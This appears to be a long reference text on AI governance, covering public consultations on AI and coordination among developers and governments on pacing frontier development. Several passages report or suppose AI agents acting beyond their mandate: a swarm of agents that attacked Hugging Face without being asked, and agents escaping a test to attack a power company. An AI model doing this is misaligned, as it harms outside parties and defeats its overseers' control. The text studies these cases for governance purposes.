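As with the Kleros jurors, extra judges improve accuracy only if their errors are independent. Three judges that always err together are right no more often than one, though their agreement inspires more confidence. Using models from different providers helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer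 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Wording that manipulates one mediator would also work on others that use the same model, as with DAO delegates that share a model. The model's provider may also have a stake in the outcome, for example if the dispute is about how to regulate AI companies.

Complaints about single cases don't reveal the blind spot, because each ruling reads well. An organiser can look for it by comparing outcomes for different kinds of people, and by having a person and a model from another company review a sample of finished cases. The person's review matters more, because models often make the same mistakes. Giving human mediators regular work costs more than calling them in only when needed, but after a few years without cases they may no longer be available.

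### Questions to ask before deployment

1. How many fake accounts would change the result, and what would they cost? Add invented votes to old data until the ranking changes.
2. What does the check on participants reveal, and to whom? How can people who fail it or refuse it still take part?
3. Who could lose from a successful deal without being party to it, and how would they find out?
4. Does any agent see the confidential data of its principal's competitors?
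5. What does the agent do when it meets a copy of itself in a test?
6. What records remain afterwards, and who can force their release?
7. Which parties have weaker agents or none, and who will pay to equip them?
8. Which company's model does each part depend on, including the part that checks the others?
9. Who can stop the tool, and how would the group carry on without it?
10. What evidence would make the organiser cancel the result? Publish the answer before the process starts, when nobody knows whom it will favour.

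## Giving the public a say in how AI is built and governed

An organiser can keep out every fake participant and still run a consultation that changes nothing. Six steps lead from a question about AI to an effect:

1. *Choose a question that somebody has the power to act on.* A county council can decide whether its own staff may use chatbots, but not how a company trains them.
2. *Recruit.* The organiser invites everybody, draws people by lot, or does one and then the other.
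3. *Collect views*, through a questionnaire or through statements that participants vote on.
4. *Deliberate.* A smaller group hears evidence, argues and works out what it can recommend.
5. *Report.* The organiser publishes the recommendations, the support for each, the number of participants and how it chose them.
6. *Answer the participants.* Whoever has the power says which recommendations it will carry out, which it won't, and why.

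The simplest test of the whole process is to ask what the body in charge did differently afterwards.

### California asks about AI and work

Engaged California, a programme run by the state's Office of Data and Innovation, opened its first statewide consultation on 7 May 2026. It asked how AI might affect people's work and the economy, and what the government should do about it. The state can act on at least part of this, since it funds job training and sets the rules on notice of layoffs.

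Two weeks later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on AI and the workforce. *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (California Governor's Office, 2026) lists the order's tasks, including a review of severance pay, a dashboard of AI's effects on each sector and, within 180 days, proposals for updating the law on layoff notices. *California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) quotes the order's requirement that agencies incorporate the consultation's findings "to the extent practicable". This duty is weak because each agency judges for itself what is practicable. But Newsom decided early who should use the results and for what, which few organisers do.

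Anyone could fill in the online questionnaire until 2 July, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). Respondents gave their industry, their expectations for their workplace, their ideas for lawmakers, and their age, gender and ethnicity (Route Fifty, *California’s ‘digital democracy’ initiative invites residents to help shape AI policy*, 2026). Engaged California's invitation (2026) started with a list of five concerns, such as whether entry-level jobs would disappear and whether anyone could trust AI's work. The list included no possible benefits, which probably nudged people towards writing about harm. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 survey of Californians also found anxiety about AI, so the concern didn't come only from the list, but the consultation is a poor guide to how strong that concern is.

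The live forums were new to the programme. *California wants to hear from you*, from the state's Office of Data and Innovation, describes a lottery among people who had answered the questionnaire and asked to join, followed by facilitated online discussions in small groups. The groups were meant to reflect the state's workforce, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026). That suits a question about jobs, though it gives retired people little voice. As with Camden's panel, the lottery could choose only from people who had already shown an interest.

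Engaged California's *What we heard*, which the state announced on 13 October, reports that over 2,700 people took part. That is about one Californian in 14,000, compared with one resident in 19 in Bowling Green. The figure combines people who only filled in the questionnaire with people who also joined the discussions. A recommendation means something different if two thousand people typed it into a form than if sixty people agreed on it after hearing objections.

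The three themes with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). None of these is mainly about jobs, perhaps because people who were asked about work raised concerns that bothered them more. The state also used AI to turn the comments into recommendations, which may have affected how they were grouped, as Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement* reports. Agencies working on severance and layoff notices will find little to use in the three themes.

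It is hard to find a decision that the report changed. Newsom signed laws on AI-related job losses and workplace surveillance on 30 September (Business Standard, *California governor Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026), two weeks before the report came out. Officials may have seen early findings, but the legislature had already written the bills.

On 18 November the state published recommendations for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a power to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency. They fit the participants' wish for accountability and safety rules. However, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (California Governor's Office, 2026) credits four experts and the state's emergency office with the advice, and *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) links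 the work to cyberattacks by AI agents, so the state would probably have made these proposals without the consultation. The consultation's influence is more likely to show in the layoff proposals, due by 17 November, because Newsom told the agencies responsible for them to use its findings.

AB 2103, which writes the programme into state law, was enacted on 19 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026). A supporter quoted in the California Legislature's analysis argued that this would keep the programme going across administrations, which matters because Newsom leaves office in January. But under the bill's terms, the state has to pick new topics, and agencies have to cooperate, only once there is enough money in the budget (GovBuddy, *AB 2103*, 2026).

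### What the wildfire figures count

Engaged California's first topic, in 2025, was recovery from the Los Angeles fires. A newspaper essay reported over 900 participants and 1,300 comments, while Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, writing for the state, reported that more than 3,000 people were invited and that there were over 2,500 comments and 3,977 votes.

The 3,000 are people who received an invitation, and the 900 are people who took part. The state's comment total covers March to August, so the essay's lower total may come from an earlier date or a single phase. Votes are the worst guide to the number of people, because one person can vote on many options. If all 900 participants voted, they averaged between four and five votes each. The governor's office speaks of thousands of local voices, which is certainly true of comments and votes but may not be true of people.

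The state also describes the results both as an action plan built on five top needs and as 19 recommendations, which may be the same plan at two levels of detail. Families who lost their houses would care more about how many of the recommendations the state has carried out.

### A county writes rules for its own AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked only how its own government should use AI, a narrower question than California's. In July 2025 the county council voted 3–1 to put the question to a civic assembly, a randomly chosen group of residents, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* (2026). The nonprofit Civic Genius mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, and chose a representative group from the people who replied.

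KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account of the three weekends that followed, in May and June 2026. Members received $500 and childcare. They questioned experts, studied a list of the AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a caller with a heart attack reaching an automated emergency line that was slow to understand. Some hadn't known how much AI the county used. One tool suggests questions to 911 call takers.

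Accounts disagree about the assembly's size. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* gives 40 residents, but KNKX and Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* both give 29. Most likely 40 started and 29 finished, which fits the voting. A proposal that the county should use AI to help employees, and not to replace whole departments, got 79 per cent. That matches 23 votes out of 29 but is impossible with 40 voters, since 31 votes would be 77.5 per cent and 32 would be 80. If 40 started and 29 finished, more than a quarter of the assembly dropped out, and the proposal fell one vote short of the 80 per cent it needed.

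The assembly approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. It recommended that staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, that humans always make the final decisions, and that a new oversight board of experts, residents and employees audit the systems. The final report also lists the proposals that got between 50 and 80 per cent support, so the council can see where residents were split. Members disagreed, for instance, about whether the county should drop a system once its error rate passed 15 per cent or a threshold nearer 5 per cent.

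Two choices by those in charge weakened the exercise. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, so members couldn't question the people they were writing rules for. The facilitators also kept steering the discussion back to what the county controls. That was sensible, but some members cared most about the environmental cost of data centres. They wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators included them in an appendix.

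Council members said they would consider turning the proposals into law. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, reports that the council recognized the assembly's work in July, but this does not commit the council to act. The oversight board will be the easiest proposal to check, because a year from now people can see whether it exists.

### Taiwan's assembly on fraudulent advertisements

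In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, which had held meetings on generative AI in 2023, took up the problem of online advertisements that used AI-made likenesses of famous people to sell fake investments. It sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and, from those who volunteered, chose about 450 people to match the population. They met online for a day in groups of about ten, with software managing the discussion, and a law followed within months.

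Participants strongly supported making platforms verify who pays for an advertisement and share liability for victims' losses if they don't. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify advertisers and advertisements to disclose AI-made likenesses.

The government would probably have passed a law anyway, since it was already under pressure to stop the scams and four months is very little time to write one. The assembly may have had more effect on what the law could demand. It is easier for ministers to impose duties on powerful foreign companies when they can point to a representative group of citizens who heard the arguments and asked for those duties.

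### Writing public opinion into a model

Governments can only regulate AI models from outside, but developers can use public input in training them. Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Anthropic was already training its models with a "constitution", a list of written principles, and the experiment replaced that list with one from the public.

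About 1,000 US adults, recruited to resemble the population, used Polis to say how an AI system should behave. They cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. The researchers removed irrelevant and repeated statements, kept those with enough support in both opinion groups that Polis found, and merged those that expressed the same idea. They reworded each as an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "The AI should admit what it doesn't know" would become "Choose the response that most clearly admits what it doesn't know".

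During training, the model wrote two answers to a prompt, and an AI judge chose between them according to a principle drawn at random. A second model learned from these choices to score answers, and the first model then learned to write answers that scored well. Merging duplicate principles mattered because the principles were drawn at random. If the list has 50 principles, each is used in about 2 per cent of the comparisons, so an idea that survived in five different wordings would be used in about 10 per cent.

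About half of the ideas in the public's list were also in Anthropic's. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) compared two models trained the same way on the two lists. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics and on ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, such as age and disability. When asked about a contentious subject, it was more likely to recast the question in a positive way, whereas the other model might refuse.

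Anthropic kept one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, and added it to the constitution of Claude 3, which it released in March 2024. The change was small, but it can be traced to the public, and customers used the model. Anthropic hasn't made public voting a regular part of writing its constitutions. Its own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026 and asked outside experts for comments.

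OpenAI started in 2023 by giving ten teams $100,000 each to test ways of collecting public input, and said beforehand that the results would not bind the company. The grants supported several tools that appear earlier in this reference, including generative social choice and a project by vTaiwan with the think tank Chatham House. It is hard to identify anything the grants changed in OpenAI's models, although the company set up a team to continue the work.

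OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. In a survey it published in August 2025, more than 1,000 people from different countries ranked possible answers to sensitive prompts. Researchers compared these rankings with the ones implied by the Model Spec. The two mostly agreed, and the researchers drafted changes to the spec where they differed. OpenAI adopted some changes and explained why it rejected others, a more direct response than most public bodies give participants. For example, it declined to allow political messages tailored to particular groups because of the risk of mass persuasion. In early 2026, its researchers followed the survey with CoVal, a dataset that records people's rankings and their reasons for them. But OpenAI chose the prompts and decided which changes to accept, and these affect users only to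 the extent that training makes the models follow them.

The Collective Intelligence Project has also run the Global Dialogues since 2024. In each round, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI on Remesh. With 60 countries, that is about 17 people per country, which is enough for a rough picture of opinion among internet users worldwide but too few to estimate opinion in a single country such as Kenya. Participants have repeatedly said they trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The dialogues fail at the first of the six steps, because nobody with power over AI has promised to act on the answers. The project also builds tests of AI models based on what communities say they want, but developers can choose whether to run them.

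### Whether the exercises are for show

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on US urban policy, argued in 1969 that consulting people without giving them any power is tokenism. She ranked it well below forms of participation in which citizens can make officials bargain. By her standard, every exercise in this section is tokenism, because the body in charge of each one could ignore the result.

It could even do harm. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people how its models should behave and then does what it had already planned. People who might have pressed for a law now think the company has heard them, and its critics have to argue against a process that looks democratic. If the company had asked nobody, the public would at least know that it had no say.

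The table sets what each body did against what it would probably have done anyway.

| Exercise | Who could act on it | What they did afterwards | Would they have done it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged California on AI and work, 2026 | Governor, agencies and legislature | Nothing clearly traceable to the findings by mid-November | Not applicable yet |
| Snohomish assembly, 2026 | County council | Recognised the work | Not applicable yet |
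| Taiwan's assembly on fraud, 2024 | Ministry and legislature | Passed a law that matched a main recommendation | Some law, yes; perhaps not one this strict |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic | Added one principle to a released model | Probably not |
| OpenAI's survey, 2025 | OpenAI | Changed parts of the Model Spec and explained some refusals | Some changes, probably not |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | Nobody in particular | No clear change | Not applicable |

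Anthropic and OpenAI both changed something because of what the public told them, so the charge of tokenism is too strong. But neither gave up much to do so, and no developer has yet delayed a product or given up revenue because a public panel asked it to. Taiwan's law was expensive for the platforms, not for the legislators who passed it. A sceptic can reasonably say that public input works when the body in charge has no strong objection. That is still useful, because somebody has to make the decisions about a model's behaviour, and most of them aren't worth much money to the developer.

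Assemblies can also be defended for their effect on members, whether or not they influence decisions. In Snohomish County, Hillary Moralez, a self-described Luddite who had hoped to stop the county's use of AI, came to see its value for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who uses AI every day, said he had started to take its social effects into account. This benefits the 29 members, but it is a weak reason to run an assembly for a county of more than 800,000 people unless the council also uses the members' conclusions.

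Observers struggle to judge how much a public consultation influenced a decision, mainly because nobody records what officials would have decided without it. Before the consultation opens, the body in charge can draft that decision, deposit the draft with an auditor, and publish it next to the final one. If the two are identical, either the public agreed with the officials or the officials didn't listen, and the list of rejected recommendations will usually show which. This takes a few days of staff time, so if officials refuse, they may not intend to let the consultation change their decision.

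## Agreeing limits among AI developers and governments

No AI developer has yet delayed a product because a public panel asked it to, but several have said they would slow down if their rivals did too. A company that spends three extra months on safety work may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. If its rivals are using their models to help build the next ones, it may also fall further behind every month. A developer can therefore keep racing even if it would prefer that everyone were cautious, because it fears being the only one that is.

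### Which problem the developers have

Developers with those preferences are in a stag hunt, but if each would rather race while the others wait, they have a free-rider problem. Some may prefer a race even to a slowdown that includes everybody. In that case there is no better joint outcome for them to reach, so coordination technology cannot help them.

Even a stag hunt is difficult with several hunters. In the first section's example, a party had to be more than two thirds sure of its partner before joining. Suppose a developer has four rivals and caution is worthwhile only if all four are cautious. If it is 90 per cent sure of each, independently, the chance that all four are cautious is about 66 per cent, just below the two-thirds threshold. One doubtful rival can lower the chance further, to 56 per cent if the developer is 98 per cent sure of three rivals but only 60 per cent sure of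 the fourth.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, describes a "collective action problem" in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI made a similar point when he signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, writing that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. These remarks don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a lone cautious party does worst in both. To tell which, we would need to know whether a company would wait if it were sure that all its rivals would.

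On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would limit how quickly companies can use a new model to improve the next one. The law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with 14 days under the rule Anthropic has adopted on its own, according to Reuters, as cited in Parekh (2026), *AI*. Anthropic's willingness to wait longer if everyone has to is some evidence that it is acting as a player would in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race, and a leader may like a rule that slows everyone behind it.

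Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Anyone who believes that would race even if certain that the others would wait. The president's remarks therefore describe a free-rider problem, or a contest that he doesn't want to end, whereas the companies' statements mostly describe a coordination problem.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

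GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic used to promise to pause developing and deploying its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

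The current version, in force since 8 July, contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and these apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

- *When Anthropic is ahead*: if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
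- *When all competitors are careful*: if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- *When one competitor has a better safeguard*: if Anthropic could copy it at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

These promises leave out what may be the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the promises don't cover, but it has not committed to pausing. It also judges for itself whether a promise's conditions are met, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

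### A letter, three steps and a speed limit

By late July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The organisers published names from the start instead of hiding signatures as in a conditional letter. Hiding them was probably unnecessary, because the signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and employees take little risk by agreeing with their company's leaders.

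John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the industry may need ways to coordinate. It did this well by showing everyone in the industry that people at competing companies wanted the option of slowing down. But no signer promised to slow down, and no company agreed to pay for a slowdown.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

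1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what others did. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have had such access since mid-October. Their job is to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but unlike those supervisors, who have legal authority, METR's researchers are there at Anthropic's invitation.

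Sam Altman said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI will have kept this promise if it names a team and gives it the same access. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, also endorsed pacing but seems to have meant something different. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities to the public. That would protect the public from some misuse, but a company could still use an unreleased model to build a stronger one, which is what worries Amodei most.

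The 14-day wait targets that process directly. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days and uses each one to build the next. If work stopped during the wait, 14 days would lengthen the cycle by about 12 per cent, and 60 to 90 days by 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can carry on with the older model. Anthropic also says it has delayed the first large stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement. There was no sign that investors punish caution, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

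### The accord and the US–China dialogue

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe its commitments as voluntary. On 3 December, the companies and the government agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

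These dates make the accord easier for outsiders to check than most of the year's promises. But none of the milestones limits speed, so a company could meet all of them while developing models faster than before. Each company also hires its own auditor. Under Anthropic's scaling policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend on its business for their success. The accord's auditors should meet the same standard.

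Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to start a dialogue on AI, but neither government has promised any limits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

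| Commitment | What it requires | Does it depend on others? | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Delaying highly capable models in two situations | Yes, on rivals' progress or safeguards | Anthropic, its board and a trust that helps oversee it; outside reviewers for some reports | Internal investigation; public notice is optional |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing from the signers | No | Nobody needs to | Nothing to breach |
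| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders | No at Anthropic; OpenAI followed its lead | The evaluators | They can report it |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Not using a new model to improve the next one for two weeks | No | Embedded evaluators could | Damage to its reputation |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an auditor | Six companies signed together, with fixed dates | Hired auditor and board committee | No legal penalty |
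| US–China dialogue | Talks and warnings about incidents | Yes, it needs both governments | Each relies on the other's reports | No announced penalty |

### Writing a promise that can take effect

A conditional promise can fail just because of its wording. Anthropic has promised to match strong safeguards once there is strong evidence that all competitors have them. If two companies both made this promise and neither had the safeguards yet, neither would have to act, and both would be keeping their word. To avoid this, each company has to promise to adopt the safeguards if the others sign the same promise, and all the promises have to start on the same date.

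An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed it. The signers would have to agree on one text, the companies it concerns, the threshold, a deadline and who will announce that enough have signed. For example, six companies might each promise to wait 75 days before using a new model to build the next one, with the promises taking effect once five of them have signed and admitted evaluators.

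The number of companies that must sign before an agreement takes effect influences whether any are tempted to stay out. Suppose each of six companies gains 4 from a joint slowdown but loses 2 for every rival that keeps racing. Slowing down is still worth 2 to each signer if one rival stays out, but nothing if two do, so a threshold of five ensures that signers benefit. But each company would prefer to be the one that stays out, because it would benefit from the others' caution and get ahead of them. A threshold of six removes that temptation, because the agreement can't start without everyone, but it also lets any company block the agreement.

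Signers could also make joining worthwhile. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests that developers under a credible common regime would not need to protect their model weights from one another. A company that joined could therefore spend less on security than one that stayed out.

To keep its promise to slow down when it is ahead, Anthropic needs evidence about rivals' unfinished models, which the rivals keep secret. A neutral party could collect that evidence and tell each company only whether a condition holds. An organisation with evaluators in all the leading companies would already have most of the information. However, a company that is behind would want to look even further behind, so that the leader would have to wait for it to catch up. The neutral party should therefore inspect training records and test results itself.

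### Checking a limit

In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on agreements on intermediate-range missiles, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The leading developers would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. This would be harder than the comparison suggests, because a trained model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Inspectors could count the 2,692 missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed under their 1987 treaty.

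The chips that train the largest models are easier to count. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10 million chip-days, such as 100,000 chips running for 100 days, and a country declares a million chips. If inspectors could read a reliable log from any chip, checking 30 at random would give them a 96 per cent chance of finding a run that used a tenth of the declared chips. The logs would need hardware attestation, which a determined government with physical access to its own machines might be able to forge.

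The country might also hide some chips. With 20,000 hidden chips, a run of 10 million chip-days would take 500 days, so inspectors could at first ignore stocks this small. But training methods will become more efficient. Anthropic's scaling policy uses a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency as an illustration. If efficiency tripled every year, the hidden chips could train an equally capable model in 167 days after one year and 56 days after two. The treaty would have to lower its limit regularly, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller stocks.

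Counting chips can't show whether a company used its newest model to improve the next one before the waiting period ended. Someone inside the company has to check that. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for problems. Embedded evaluators could use the same logs to find out when researchers first used a model. Promises to make models safe are the hardest to check because they depend on judgement. Anthropic points out that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

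*Pacing the Frontier*, many of whose signers build frontier AI systems, says the technical and governance tools for pacing the whole frontier don't exist yet. The pilots so far support this view, since even August's double-blind evaluation at Google DeepMind used only a lightweight model. Evaluators can already check a company that gives them access, but two hostile governments have no tested way to inspect each other's largest training runs without learning how the models work.

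Governments can set up a channel for reporting incidents much sooner, because it doesn't require inspections. Suppose agents that escaped from a test in one country start attacking a power company in another. The second country's government may have only hours to decide whether its rival ordered the attack. A call saying it was an accident helps only if the officials who receive it believe it. They are more likely to believe it if both sides have already used the channel to report minor incidents they could have kept quiet. Regular drills would also show whether officials answer calls on the channel.

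### Competition law, outsiders and ageing definitions

A court might see a joint promise to develop products more slowly as an illegal agreement to restrain trade. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Companies can reduce the risk by making separate promises, as Anthropic did with its evaluators, and by not sharing their plans with one another. A law that makes every company wait isn't an agreement among competitors, which is a good reason to prefer legislation. But legislation is slow, and the Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

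An agreement also has to account for developers that don't join. A developer that delays a capability by a year loses a year of its lead over any developer that doesn't slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time well. To gain that time without losing their lead, the companies in the agreement need to be more than a year or two ahead, or outsiders have to slow down too.

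This is presumably why he combines pacing with restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But the restrictions make a global agreement harder to reach, because China would be joining a scheme whose designers want it to stay behind. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a specified capability appear within a jurisdiction. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first.

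Limits on AI capability need definitions, which quickly become outdated in this field. Anthropic revised its scaling policy four times between February and July, and two of the revisions changed the test for highly capable models, which determines when its promises to delay apply. Under that test, research by AI systems has to double the pace of progress. If capabilities would normally grow 9-fold in a year, they would have to grow 81-fold. In July, Anthropic clarified that it wouldn't count the threshold as crossed if progress would have slowed without AI and AI only kept it steady. That is a reasonable reading of "acceleration", but it means that AI systems could be doing most of the research before the promises applied. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define. A treaty is much harder to amend than a company policy, so it should name a body that can update the definition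 and set a deadline for doing so.

### The case against slowing down

Bessent described the US government's position as competition with some cooperation. He said the two countries should work together against shared risks and misunderstandings but "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, coming second could be worse than the accidents that caution would prevent. This argument is weaker against an agreement that slows both sides equally than against slowing down alone. It also assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds, which the attack on Hugging Face gives some reason to doubt.

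The Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and keep Washington's dominance. The criticism has a basis, since Amodei openly wants to preserve the American lead.

Amodei opposes a full stop to AI development, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects it to cure diseases, and he believes that careful developers can make it safe. He also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers couldn't have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had then. Delay postpones the benefits, including cures that could help people who are ill now. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safer it makes AI, which nobody can yet measure.

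Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself at all. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt better safety practices but also to join its race to build superintelligence, and that those practices are still far from adequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban would need the same checks as a slowdown, and anyone who broke it would gain a bigger advantage.

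According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, is more likely to pass a law on AI development. Trump could still veto it, and Congress would need two thirds of the votes in each house to override the veto.
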